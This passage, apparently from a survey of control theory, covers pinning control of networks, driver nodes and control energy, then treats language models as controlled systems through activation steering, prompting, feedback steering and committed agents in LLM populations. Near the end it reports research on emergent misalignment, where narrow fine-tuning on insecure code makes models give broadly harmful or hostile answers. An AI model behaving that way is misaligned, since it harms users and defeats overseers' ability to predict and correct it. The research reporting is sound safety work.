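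*Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method* (2024) used small, local, intermittent pushes to reduce extreme events in the Lorenz 96 system, a simple ring of weather-like variables. In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025), Sawada, Minamide and colleagues applied the same method to a far more detailed cyclone simulation. Every hour, their controller ran 100 forecasts from slightly different starting states. It used the differences between them to calculate where removing water vapour near the sea surface would weaken the storm by raising its central pressure.

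The cyclone weakened in five of six experiments. The most effective places to act were about 250 km from the centre, and they moved around the storm as it developed. The controller could be limited to less than 1,000 km² at a time, compared with about 100,000 km² in an earlier proposal to cool the ocean. It failed when it could act only at the very few places with the strongest expected effect.

This controller is small only in the area it acts on. It treats fewer than 40 of the model's 160,000 surface cells, but every hour it receives wind, humidity and temperature from about a million points in the atmosphere. Its pushes aren't tiny; they correspond to a 25–50% cut in evaporation from the treated sea surface. It also used the same weather model that generated the storm. Sawada and colleagues present the work as a way to search for interventions, not as evidence that people can control cyclones,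 and they haven't yet measured how often it succeeds.

A local controller also has to deal with disturbances from outside the region it controls. Sawada (2026), in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, simulated a chaotic surface of 256 × 256 points and tried to make it follow a chosen course. This worked with control points all over the surface, if they were dense and strong enough. When Sawada placed them only inside a small square, the error in the square fell at first and then grew, because errors kept flowing in from outside.

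His formula for how long control lasts is

time ≈ (1/λ) × ln[(s + λ) × E_in ÷ (b × E_out)]

Here λ is the growth rate of errors outside the square, s is the rate at which the controller removes errors inside it, and b measures how strongly the outside affects the inside. E_in and E_out are the initial differences between the actual and desired states in the two regions. Because of the logarithm, a stronger controller gains little time. Once s is much larger than λ, doubling s extends control only by the time outside errors take to double.

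The formula fits only roughly. Across 100 pairs of actual and desired courses, the same control points worked for very different lengths of time, and part of the variation came from the ratio of E_in to E_out. Sawada therefore recommends choosing a goal that differs from the natural weather only inside the region under control, such as less rain from one isolated storm. He considers it infeasible to make the whole atmosphere follow a chosen course. Forecasters keep simulated atmospheres in step with the real one by correcting the simulation all over the globe, but nobody can change the real atmosphere on that scale.

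## Choose which nodes of a network to control

Every site on a ring has two neighbours, so a designer only has to decide how far apart to put the control sites. Most networks are less even. In a power grid or an email network, a few nodes have dozens of links and many have only one. Controlling the wrong node in such a network can make control a hundred times harder. The number of nodes to control depends on the goal, because making all the nodes do the same thing takes far fewer inputs than steering each one separately.

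### The standard pinning model

Most studies of pinning control assume that the nodes are identical systems. On its own, each node follows the rule dx/dt = F(x), where x stands for all the node's variables and dx/dt for how fast they change. Links pull neighbouring nodes together, and a controller pulls a few nodes towards a reference motion s:

dx_i/dt = F(x_i) + c × Σ(x_j − x_i) + c × d_i × (s − x_i)

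The sum runs over the neighbours j of node i, and c is the coupling strength. The gain d_i is positive at pinned nodes and zero elsewhere. As in OGY control, the reference s must be a motion that a single node could follow unaided, so the controller's push is zero once every node follows it.

Whether deviations die out depends on the pattern of links. The graph's Laplacian matrix records that pattern, with each node's number of links on the diagonal and −1 for every linked pair. The next step is to add the gains to the diagonal entries of the pinned nodes. Each eigenvalue of the resulting matrix belongs to one pattern of deviations across the network, much like a wave on the ring, and the coupling shrinks that pattern at a rate of c times the eigenvalue. Meanwhile the nodes' own dynamics stretch it. The pattern with the smallest eigenvalue shrinks most slowly, so control works if

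c × smallest eigenvalue > threshold

The threshold depends only on the nodes' dynamics. Li (2005), in *Sync in Complex Dynamical Networks*, gives two thresholds for chaotic nodes that are coupled through all their variables. If the network starts close to the target, the threshold is the largest Lyapunov exponent of a single node. Guaranteeing that the network reaches the target from any starting state requires a higher threshold, the Lipschitz constant of F, which limits how fast any two states of a node can move apart.

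Raising the gain helps only up to a point. For two linked nodes, one of them pinned, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.38 at a gain of 1, 0.90 at a gain of 10 and 0.99 at a gain of 100, and it never reaches 1. At high gain the pinned node is already on the reference, and the link limits how strongly it can pull its neighbour. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Pinning Control of Complex Dynamical Networks*, therefore compare choices of node by their effect at very high gain. They calculate this effect by deleting the pinned nodes' rows and columns from the Laplacian and finding the smallest eigenvalue of the remaining matrix.

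### Three networks of 100 nodes

A star has one hub with a link to each of the other nodes, its leaves. A chain is a line of nodes. With 100 nodes and very strong pinning, the eigenvalue condition gives the following results:

| Network | Pinned nodes | Smallest eigenvalue | Coupling needed (star pinned at hub = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Hub | 1 | 1 |
| Star | One leaf | 0.0100 | 100 |
| Chain | One end | 0.00025 | 4,000 |
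| Chain | Middle | 0.00097 | 1,030 |
| Chain | Every tenth node | 0.081 | 12 |

The Lorenz system, a standard chaotic model with three variables, has a largest Lyapunov exponent of about 0.9. A star network of Lorenz systems would therefore need a coupling strength of about 0.9 if the controller pinned the hub, and about 90 if it pinned a leaf. A chain pinned at one end would need about 3,600.

When the controller pins the hub, every leaf has a direct link to a node that is on the reference. When it pins a leaf, the correction for the other 99 nodes has to pass through a single link. Liu, Xu and colleagues prove a general limit: with one pinned node, the smallest eigenvalue can't exceed that node's number of links divided by the number of other nodes. In a network of 1,000 nodes whose largest hub has 113 links, the limit is 0.113.

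Corrections spread along a chain like heat along a metal rod, so the coupling needed grows with the square of the length. Li reports that, at any fixed coupling strength, a large enough ring of nodes can't synchronize if each node is linked only to its nearest neighbours, but that adding a small fraction of random long-distance links lets it synchronize.

### One controller for a whole network

*Pinning Complex Networks by a Single Controller* (Chen, Liu and Lu, 2007) proves that in some networks, whatever their size, a controller at one node can bring every node to the reference. In a connected network whose links work in both directions, the controller can be at any node. If links work in only one direction, the pinned node must have a path to every other node.

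The theorem assumes that the coupling is strong enough, and the table shows how hard that condition can be to meet. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that very strong coupling may be impossible in practice. They also assume that a linear term can outweigh the nodes' tendency to move apart.

In their simulations, one controller brought 500 chaotic oscillators onto a chosen chaotic course. On a small-world network, which has mostly local links and a few long ones, the final coupling strength ranged from 6.2 to 39.6, depending on the type of oscillator. Doubling the number of oscillators to 1,000 made little difference in the two cases they tried. The position of the pinned node also mattered little. It made a hundredfold difference in the star, but their larger networks had random links, so every node had a similar number of them.

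The controller in these simulations pushed on a single node, but something else had to measure the whole network and adjust all its links. Chen and colleagues let the coupling strength of every link rise together until the deviations disappeared, and the formula for raising it used the deviations of all 500 oscillators.

Coupling can also be too strong, as on the ring of logistic maps. If nodes change in discrete steps, or influence each other through only some of their variables, the largest eigenvalue may have an upper limit as well. In Li's example, four Hénon maps coupled in a star synchronize if the coupling strength is between 0.342 and 0.415. Adding a fifth map lowers the upper limit below the lower limit, so no coupling strength works.

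Sorrentino, di Bernardo and colleagues found similar limits on the controller's gain in *Pinning-Controllability of Complex Networks* (2007). They simulated a network of 1,000 chaotic oscillators, coupled through two of their three variables, and pinned a tenth of them. Control failed when the gain was too low or too high. Pinning more nodes always helped.

### Whether to pin the hubs

Early researchers favoured controlling hubs. Li describes a simulation in which pinning the largest hub, with 19 links, held a network of 50 chaotic systems at an unstable fixed point. Sorrentino and colleagues compared pinning the most-connected nodes with pinning random ones, and the most-connected nodes gave smaller errors for every number of pinned nodes they tried.

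Li, Duan and Chen (2007), in *Cost and Effects of Pinning Control for Network Synchronization*, argued for pinning nodes with few links instead of hubs. They defined cost as the coupling strength times the sum of all the gains. On a star of nine nodes, pinning the hub with a gain of 300 had a cost of 3,000. Pinning the eight leaves with a gain of 1.5 each had a cost of 120, and the network synchronized faster. On an irregular network of 20 nodes, pinning the three largest hubs had a cost between 9,000 and 18,000. Pinning eleven nodes with few links had a cost of 330 and worked better.

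The hub's gain of 300 exaggerates how much less gain the leaves need on the star, because a tenth of it would still give about four fifths of the eigenvalue. But controlling the eight leaves also works better when the total gain is the same, giving a smallest eigenvalue of 1.31, compared with 0.59 for the hub. Li, Duan and Chen found the same pattern when they gave each choice of nodes on the 20-node network the same total gain.

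One side compares the number of controllers, and the other compares total gain. Pinning the hub takes one controller, while pinning the leaves takes eight but needs less total gain. Someone who has to pay for access to each node would choose the hub.

Even with a fixed number of pinned nodes, pinning the hubs isn't always best. Liu, Xu and colleagues simulated two networks of 1,000 nodes, one with a few very large hubs and one with links spread more evenly. Pinning the best-connected nodes worked better when the controller pinned less than 40% of the network. Above 60%, pinning the nodes with the fewest links worked better. This is because the smallest eigenvalue can't exceed the number of links of any unpinned node. If the controller pins all the hubs but leaves out a node with five links, the eigenvalue can't exceed 5, however many other nodes it pins.

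A better rule is to make sure that every unpinned node has a link to a pinned one, which guarantees an eigenvalue of at least 1. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested it on two real networks and compared it with other ways of choosing the same number of nodes:

| Network | Nodes | Pinned | Every node next to a pinned one | Most links | Fewest links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins that often associate | 62 | 14 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
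| Email users at a university | 1,133 | 266 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Picking the biggest hubs often wastes controllers, because hubs tend to share neighbours. Badly chosen extra controllers can add nothing. In a 13-node network with two hubs, pinning both hubs gives an eigenvalue of 1, and no choice of three to nine nodes does better.

### Full control and driver nodes

Pinning makes every node follow the same reference. A more ambitious goal is controllability, the ability to move the network from any state to any other, with each node at whatever value the controller chooses. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, asked how many separate inputs this takes. They used the linear model

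dx/dt = Ax + Bu

where x lists the states of the N nodes, A holds the strengths of the links between them, u lists the inputs and B records which nodes each input acts on. The product AB describes the inputs' effects after one link, A²B their effects after two links, and so on. The network is controllable if all these effects, up to A^(N−1)B, cover N independent directions.

Researchers seldom know the strength of every link, so Liu, Slotine and Barabási looked for structural controllability, which depends only on which links exist. If some choice of strengths makes a network controllable, almost every choice does. They call a node a driver node if it needs its own input. A procedure called maximum matching quickly finds a smallest set of driver nodes, even in networks too large for trying every possible set.

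A matching is a set of directed links in which no two links start at the same node and no two end at the same node. Each link in it lets one node steer one other node. A node that no link in the matching points to needs an input of its own. *Optimality of Fast Matching Algorithms for Random Networks* (2015) states the result as a formula:

driver nodes = max(1, N − number of links in the largest matching)

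In practice, a program makes two copies of every node, one for the links that leave it and one for the links that enter it, and then pairs up as many copies as possible. *Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics* (2016) describes this step and notes that there is usually more than one way to make the largest matching, so the same network can have several smallest sets of driver nodes.

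Full control reverses the ranking of the star and the chain. The chain of 100 nodes needs one driver node, because each node can steer the next. The star needs 98, because its largest matching has only two links, one into the hub and one out of it. The hub sends the same signal to every leaf, so it can't move one leaf without moving the others. Pinning doesn't require moving the leaves separately. Once the coupling is strong enough, differences between the leaves fade by themselves, and the controller only has to correct what they have in common. Likewise, getting a population of AI agents to follow one shared rule would take far fewer inputs than giving each agent a separate instruction.

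Liu, Slotine and Barabási applied the method to 37 real networks, including these:

| Network | Nodes | Driver nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in yeast | 4,441 | 96.5% |
| Web pages at one university | 325,729 | 67.7% |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 32.5% |
| Neurons of a roundworm | 297 | 16.5% |
| Trust between users of the website Slashdot | 82,168 | 4.5% |
| Staff of a manufacturing company | 77 | 1.3% |

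The driver nodes tended not to be hubs. The numbers of links entering and leaving each node largely determined how many drivers a network needed. Randomly rewiring the networks while keeping those numbers usually changed the fraction of drivers little, although in the Slashdot network it rose from 4.5% to 27.8%. Denser networks need fewer drivers. In a large random network with an average of k links per node, the fraction is roughly e^(−k/2), which is under 1% for ten links per node.

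*Structure controllability of complex network based on preferential matching* (2013) later qualified the finding about hubs. It used an algorithm that favours well-connected nodes as drivers, and found networks whose smallest driver sets consisted mainly of nodes with many or a moderate number of links. The directions of a network's links largely determine which kind of node is most common in these sets.

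### Why a few genes can reprogram a cell

Müller and Schuppert (2011), in *Few inputs can reprogram biological networks*, quickly objected to the figure for gene regulation, about 80% across several networks. They pointed out that biologists had turned one type of cell into another by activating five or fewer genes out of about 30,000. They suggested that genes regulate one another so closely that a cell can reach only a small part of the states that would be possible if its genes varied independently.

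Liu, Slotine and Barabási replied that reprogramming a cell only moves it from one stable state to another, which is less than full control. The cell's own dynamics produce much of that change, much as an OGY controller relies on an orbit that already exists. They also argued that 80% was probably too high even for full control. Maps of gene regulation were very incomplete, and a map with ten times as many links would reduce the fraction to about 11%. Genes that regulate themselves would lower it further, and nonlinear effects might too.

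### When the count falls to one

Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) raised a more basic objection in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*. In the linear model, a node without incoming links keeps its value forever unless the data include a link from the node to itself. They argued that hardly any real node behaves like this. For example, molecules break down, neurons return to their resting activity and animals die.

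Adding this decay gives every node a link to itself. These links form a matching that covers the network, so the number of driver nodes falls to one. Cowan and colleagues also prove this directly by attaching one input to every node, setting the links between nodes to zero and giving each node a different rate of decay. The nodes then respond differently to the same signal, so a suitable signal can bring them to any combination of values. Since the network is controllable with these link strengths, it is controllable with almost any others.

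*Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) distinguishes drivers, which supply independent signals, from driven nodes, which receive them. A single driver may have to act on every node. Cowan and colleagues found that it needs to reach only the fewest nodes from which paths lead to all the rest. In a connected network whose links run both ways, one node is enough.

Cowan and colleagues called the conclusion that one input can control nearly any network neither reasonable nor practical, and took it as a reason to doubt the structural controllability method. The method treats very weak links and strong ones alike. They thought it more important to ask whether a system is almost uncontrollable.

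### The energy that control takes

A two-node version of their proof shows what "almost uncontrollable" means. Suppose one input pushes equally on two unlinked nodes whose values decay at rates of 1 and 1.1 per second. The controller must bring the first node to 1 and have the second end at 0, which is possible only because the two rates differ slightly. Even with unlimited time, this takes at least 441 times as much energy (the square of the input's strength, added up over time) as bringing the first node to 1 and letting the second end at any value. The lowest-energy signal drives the first node to about 16 and the second to about 15, then pushes hard in the other direction to bring them back.

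For more nodes, the extra cost of moving node i alone is the product, over every other node k, of

[(p_i + p_k) ÷ (p_i − p_k)]²

where p_i and p_k are the rates of decay. With ten nodes that decay at rates of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, moving only the fifth takes about 140 billion times as much energy as it would take if the other nodes didn't matter. The network still passes the test for controllability with one input.

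In 2012, Gang Yan and colleagues derived upper and lower bounds on the energy needed to control a network and showed how these bounds depend on the time allowed. In 2013, Jie Sun and Adilson Motter showed that computers often fail to find a working control signal for networks that are controllable in theory. As they added inputs, the success rate jumped from almost zero to almost one. With too few inputs to reach that jump, greater numerical precision generally didn't solve the problem. They also found that the path to a nearby state is often long, as in the two-node example.

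Such detours matter most in real systems, where a linear model usually holds only near one state. A long detour may take the system out of the region where the model applies. Adding inputs takes more work at the start but keeps the path short. A practical controller may therefore need many more driver nodes than the minimum.

### When the nodes are nonlinear

In 2019, Junjie Jiang and Ying-Cheng Lai tested whether linear controllability identifies the right nodes to control in nonlinear networks. They used models of plants and their pollinators, based on real ecological networks, and a model of gene regulation. These systems can collapse suddenly when conditions pass a tipping point. Jiang and Lai ranked the nodes by how well controlling each one could restore the system after a collapse, then ranked the same nodes by how often each appeared in a smallest set of driver nodes.

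Nodes with many links ranked as the most useful for recovery, whereas nodes with few links appeared most often among the drivers. Jiang and Lai concluded that linear controllability was irrelevant to these systems.

Their result is consistent with the matching theorem, because recovery from a collapse is a different task from full control. As in cell reprogramming, the target is a state the system can maintain, and a hub is useful because it affects many nodes in the same way. But people often want a controller for recovery, and a list of driver nodes could then lead them to the wrong nodes. Liu, Slotine and Barabási had expected nonlinearity to reduce the number of drivers. Their expectation and this result can both be right, because a system may need fewer inputs than the linear model predicts, but at different nodes.

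### How failure shows

Pinning can fail when the target is a motion that the nodes can't follow on their own. Suppose that every node drifts away from the target at a constant rate b and has no other dynamics. In a star with the hub held at the target, each leaf settles at a distance of b/c from it, where c is the coupling strength. In a chain of 100 nodes held at one end, the links nearest the pinned node have to offset the drift of all the nodes beyond them, and the far end settles 4,950 times as far from the target as a leaf of the star does. The controller also has to keep pushing, just as it does when it holds the Hénon map away from its fixed point.

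Differences between nodes have a similar effect. If each node drifts at its own rate, they cannot all follow the same motion. Stronger coupling brings their motions closer together but never makes them identical. The pinning theorems assume identical nodes, which are rare outside simulations.

If the coupling is too weak, the pinned node stays on target while nodes far from it deviate. In a chain, the deviations that the coupling corrects most slowly are largest at the end farthest from the pinned node. A controller that measures only the pinned node and its neighbours could miss the failure.

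In a network with one-way links, some nodes may have no path from any pinned node. A higher gain or stronger coupling has no effect on them. The only remedies are to pin one of those nodes or add a link.

An engineer who can vary the coupling can tell these cases apart by raising it. Errors from weak coupling vanish once the coupling passes the threshold, while errors from an unsuitable target or unequal nodes shrink gradually. Nodes that the controller can't reach don't respond. If the errors grow, the coupling may already be above its upper limit, or it may be pushing nodes apart. *Secure Analysis of Dynamic Networks under Pinning Attacks against Synchronization* (Li, Shi and Chen, 2019) describes a case where the coupling pushes nodes apart and control fails even if the controller pins every node, because its pushes act in the same harmful way as the links.

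Networks that depend on a few hubs are also vulnerable to losing them. Li reports that removing 5% of the nodes at random from a network with large hubs hardly affected its ability to synchronize, but removing the best-connected 1% nearly halved the relevant eigenvalue. An attacker can also pin nodes instead of removing them. Li, Shi and Chen model this as a game in which a defender decides which nodes to protect, and the attacker sees that decision before choosing which nodes to attack.

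## Steering an AI model through few inputs

The developers of a language model know the strength of every connection in it, whereas biologists don't know the strength of every connection between the genes in a cell. But the developers can't tell from a list of billions of connections which small input would change a particular behaviour, so researchers have had to find such inputs by experiment. They have tried making a fixed change to the model's internal activity, adding a few words to the prompt, and briefly training a small part of the model.

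### Adding a direction to the activations

A language model processes each token in a series of layers. Activations are the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Llama 2 7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, has 32 layers, each of which passes on 4,096 activations per token.

To steer a trait such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), a researcher collects questions that each have two answers, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't. The researcher records the activations for both kinds of answer at one layer, averages each kind and subtracts:

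direction = average with the trait − average without it

While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of this direction to the activations at that layer:

new activations = activations + a × direction

A positive value of *a* should strengthen the trait, and a negative value should weaken it. Once the direction is fixed, *a* is the only number to adjust, so this controller has a single input.

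Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, apply the same subtraction to personality traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a program can derive one from just a written description of the trait. Developers can then subtract the vector to suppress a trait that fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) has accidentally introduced, or use the vector only to monitor the trait.

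*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) measured how far directions of this kind move a model, and their side effects, in four models with 7 or 8 billion weights and for seven traits, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination (making up facts). On new two-answer questions, steering shifted the probability of the answer showing the trait by 12.4 percentage points on average. Random directions of the same size had almost no effect, so the result depends on the direction and not just on disturbing the model.

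Raj chose each setting to move the trait as far as possible without lowering the model's scores on any of three general tests by more than a fixed limit. The settings then faced new questions, both on the trait and on the general tests. There were 56 combinations of model, trait and direction:

| Permitted loss (percentage points) | Combinations with a usable setting | Settings that also passed on new questions |
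|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Most failures at the 1-point limit came from lost ability, not from a weaker effect on the trait. Some of these failures may be statistical noise, since a loss that small is hard to rule out with about 1,500 questions per test.

The 3-point limit protects only the abilities that are tested. Settings chosen under it still lowered accuracy on school maths problems by 10.24 points on average. Raj used only 64 problems, so the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases.

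Steering was also less orderly when the models wrote freely instead of choosing between two answers. Another language model rated the texts from 0 to 4 for each trait:

| Trait | Steered down | Not steered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Sycophancy rose and fell with the input. Hallucination rose whichever way Raj pushed the input, so someone who used it to make a model more truthful would have made the model hallucinate slightly more. Raj didn't check the ratings against human judgements.

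### Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether steering directions work better than simpler methods. The researchers tried to make two models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, include each of 500 concepts in their answers to unrelated requests. A language model gave every answer three scores from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any of them is zero.

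Wu and colleagues also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text. Here a score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Method | Detection | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained changes to activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA (small trained additions to the weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
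| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe (one direction trained only to detect) | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference of averages was the best detector in the comparison but a poor way to steer. A direction can reliably show that a concept is present without being effective for steering. For an overseer, directions like these may be more useful for detecting concepts than for steering the model.

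Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn a large dictionary of directions without labelled examples. Wu and colleagues found that these directions did worse still, with a steering score of 0.165. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes that ranking and argues that sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two models. Some newer methods had a stronger effect than prompting, but every method that did so by acting on activations also did more damage elsewhere. On the smaller model, a method called A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.31 points and lowered the relevance score by 0.48, while a prompt raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered the relevance score by 0.11.

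The damage also grew when the requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish instead of English. The difference of averages still raised the concept score by 0.31 points, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 points and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. Someone who monitored only the concept score would have missed this damage.

These results don't count against small inputs in general, because a prompt is a small input too. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the average score for prompting rose from 0.71 on the model with 2 billion weights to 1.07 on the one with 9 billion, while the score for the difference of averages stayed at 0.24. If controllers had to grow with the system they control, the larger model should have been harder to steer with a short text. Developers train these models to follow instructions, so a prompt only has to name the behaviour. The larger model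 was probably easier to steer because it had learned to follow instructions better.

### Prompts as control inputs

In control theory, an output is reachable from a starting state if some sequence of inputs leads to it. Output controllability means that every output in a chosen set is reachable from every starting state. In a dialogue with a language model, the starting state is the text so far and the inputs are the user's next messages.

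Researchers first applied these definitions to language models in 2023. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) defined a model as controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text makes the model almost certain to produce that sentence within a limited number of steps. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) tested control over only the next token. It found that, for passages from Wikipedia, a prompt of at most ten tokens could make the model output the token that actually came next in over 97% of cases.

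Steering a model to one chosen token is much easier than steering it to a whole chosen text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, choosing one token takes 15.6 bits, so a ten-token prompt carries at most 156 bits, while a 1,000-token answer could carry 15,600. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, ten-token prompts can reach only a tiny fraction of the possible answers. This is Ashby's counting argument again, and as before, a controller can get around the limit when many outcomes are acceptable. Most people need only a polite or correct answer, and an enormous number of 1,000-token texts would qualify.

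In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) tested control over such coarse properties. They asked three models with 3 or 4 billion weights for stories at a given level of formality, from 0 to 1, and a separate program scored the results. If a story missed the target, the next message gave the model the requested level, the level it had produced, and whether that was too formal or too informal.

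Without examples in the prompt, none of the three models could reach the whole range within five turns. With five examples, two could do so from at least 90% of the starting conversations, but the third, SmolLM3-3B, could not.

A model can be fully controllable in this sense and still not do what the user asks. If it wrote formal stories when asked for informal ones, and the reverse, it would still reach every level. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measured the gap between the request and the result. The typical gap was 0.09 for Qwen3-4B, the best of the three models. It was about 0.25 for a model with 14 billion weights that received no examples, not much better than the 0.33 that random levels would give. Larger models in the same family could reach more of the range, but accuracy hardly improved beyond about 4 billion weights.

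The corrections in these dialogues are closed-loop control, but the models' outputs often failed to settle. They overshot the requested level even though each message included both the target and the last result. On other tasks, one of the models, Gemma3-4B, produced odd or even numbers on request almost perfectly, while the best of several image generators typically missed the requested number of objects by 3.5 when asked for between 0 and 20.

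Cheng and colleagues estimate what is reachable by trying inputs at random. Suppose there are N possible outcomes, and a tester wants to see every outcome that at least a fraction p of inputs would produce. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, the tester needs at least N trials and at least

ln(δ/N) ÷ ln(1 − p)

If each of ten outcomes occurs on 5% of randomly chosen inputs, 104 trials are enough to see all ten at least once with 95% confidence. If each occurs on only one input in a million, it takes about 5.3 million trials. Random testing can therefore show that a behaviour is easy to produce, but showing that it is nearly impossible takes a very large number of trials. The results also apply only when nobody is deliberately searching for the rare input.

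### Steering on average and steering every output

Steering a model with a constant direction is open-loop control. The direction comes from measured activations, but while the model runs, the push doesn't depend on what the model is doing.

Suppose a trait should have a strength of 5, and three prompts would produce strengths of 1, 3 and 5 without steering. Adding 2 to each gives 3, 5 and 7. The average is now 5, but two of the three outputs are wrong, including one that was right before. A controller that measured the strength first would add 4, 2 and 0.

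Raj, Wu and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues report scores averaged over many outputs, which can't establish that steering works on any particular output. Earlier work had found that even when the average looks good, steering often has little effect on some questions and the opposite of the intended effect on others. Braun (2026) studied this variation in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using Llama 2 7B and 36 sets of two-answer questions.

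Braun found that steering was less reliable when the differences between individual pairs of answers pointed in different directions, and when activations with and without the trait overlapped along the average direction. Both patterns suggest that the model doesn't represent the trait as a single straight line. A developer can check for them before steering, but a trait that fails the check needs a different kind of controller.

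Engineers usually correct open-loop errors with feedback. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) treats the layers of a model as time steps and standard steering as proportional control, in which each correction is proportional to the remaining error. Such a controller never fully removes a recurring error. If every layer adds 1 to the error and the controller then removes half of the total, the error before each correction settles at 2 instead of 0. Nguyen and colleagues add a term that accumulates past errors, which removes this offset, and another that damps sudden changes.

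However, they calculate the errors in advance, from averages over two sets of prompts. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, point out that this makes the method open-loop in effect. Their controller measures the strength of the trait at every layer while the model runs, and adjusts the activations in proportion to its difference from a target. They calculate the gains with linear-quadratic control, which Grigoriev and colleagues also used on the ring of logistic maps. This works because each layer behaves almost linearly for the activations that occur in practice.

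At each layer, the finished controller takes one measurement and sets the strength of one push. Designing it takes far more information, as it did for the metal ribbon. In a model with 4,096 activations per token, the linear approximation of a single layer has about 17 million entries. Skifstad and colleagues report that their method controls toxicity, truthfulness and refusal better than earlier steering methods.

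Feedback can correct only the errors it measures. This controller measures how strongly the activations point in a direction associated with a trait such as truthfulness, not whether the sentence is true. If the direction is a poor stand-in for the trait, the controller will hold the wrong quantity steady. Pushing harder doesn't help either. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies feedback to models that control robots and recalculates the push at every time step, but it has to cap the push because stronger pushes make the robot worse at its task.

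A steering direction built from a model's own activations can strengthen only what the model already represents, just as the small nudges of OGY control can hold a chaotic system only on orbits it already has. For example, steering may make a model more likely to admit ignorance, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. Unlike an OGY nudge, which shrinks to zero at the target, a constant steering direction keeps pushing, as it did with the third prompt in the example.

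### Small changes that make a model worse

Small inputs select among behaviours that a model can already produce, so they can select bad ones. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow, covertly harmful task makes it misbehave broadly. After they trained a model on examples of code with security flaws, it also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code.

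Producing such a model takes little effort. The training runs in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) each took between 20 and 75 minutes on a single processor. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a correction to each chosen table of weights. The correction is the product of two thin tables, whose width is called the rank. For a table of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, a correction of rank 32 has 2 × 32 × 4,096 = 262,144 adjustable numbers, or 1.6% of the original 16.8 million. A large model contains hundreds of such tables, so the corrections are small compared with the model but not with an OGY controller.

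Changing fewer numbers in a model doesn't necessarily narrow the effect on its behavior. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. The model became broadly misaligned when trained with rank-32 LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights, but not when all its weights were trained on the same data.

The same study compared the shift each kind of training caused in the model's activations with a direction associated with misalignment, a general pattern of bad behaviour. It used the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. LoRA at rank 1, the smaller change, moved the model towards misalignment, with a cosine of 0.17, while training all the weights moved it slightly away, with a cosine of −0.10. A cosine of 0.17 is well above chance,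 since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions typically have a cosine of less than 0.02.

This result comes from one model and one dataset, and it also depended on the rank and on how fast the model learned. But it still shows that an overseer can't use the number of weights a change touches, or the subject of the training examples, to judge how far the change will spread. In control terms, the developers chose an input for its effect on one output and didn't measure its effect on the others.

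### A few committed agents in a population

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes the closest counterpart of pinning control among AI models, an experiment on groups of agents that all ran on the same language model. In each round, the program paired agents at random and asked both to choose a name, such as Q or M. Each agent gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents saw a record of their own last few games, usually five, but the prompt didn't mention that they belonged to a group. Groups of up to 200 agents still settled on a shared name.

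The researchers then started groups in full agreement on one of two names and added committed agents, which always chose the other name whatever happened. These agents work like pinned nodes with a very high gain. The table gives the number needed to convert the group. The "strong" name is the one that groups of that model more often settled on when they started without any history:

| Model | Group size | To overturn the strong name | To overturn the weak name |
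|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The same intervention could require one agent in 48 or two thirds of the group, depending on the model and on which name the group already used. When the minority was below the threshold, the group ended up in a mixed state.

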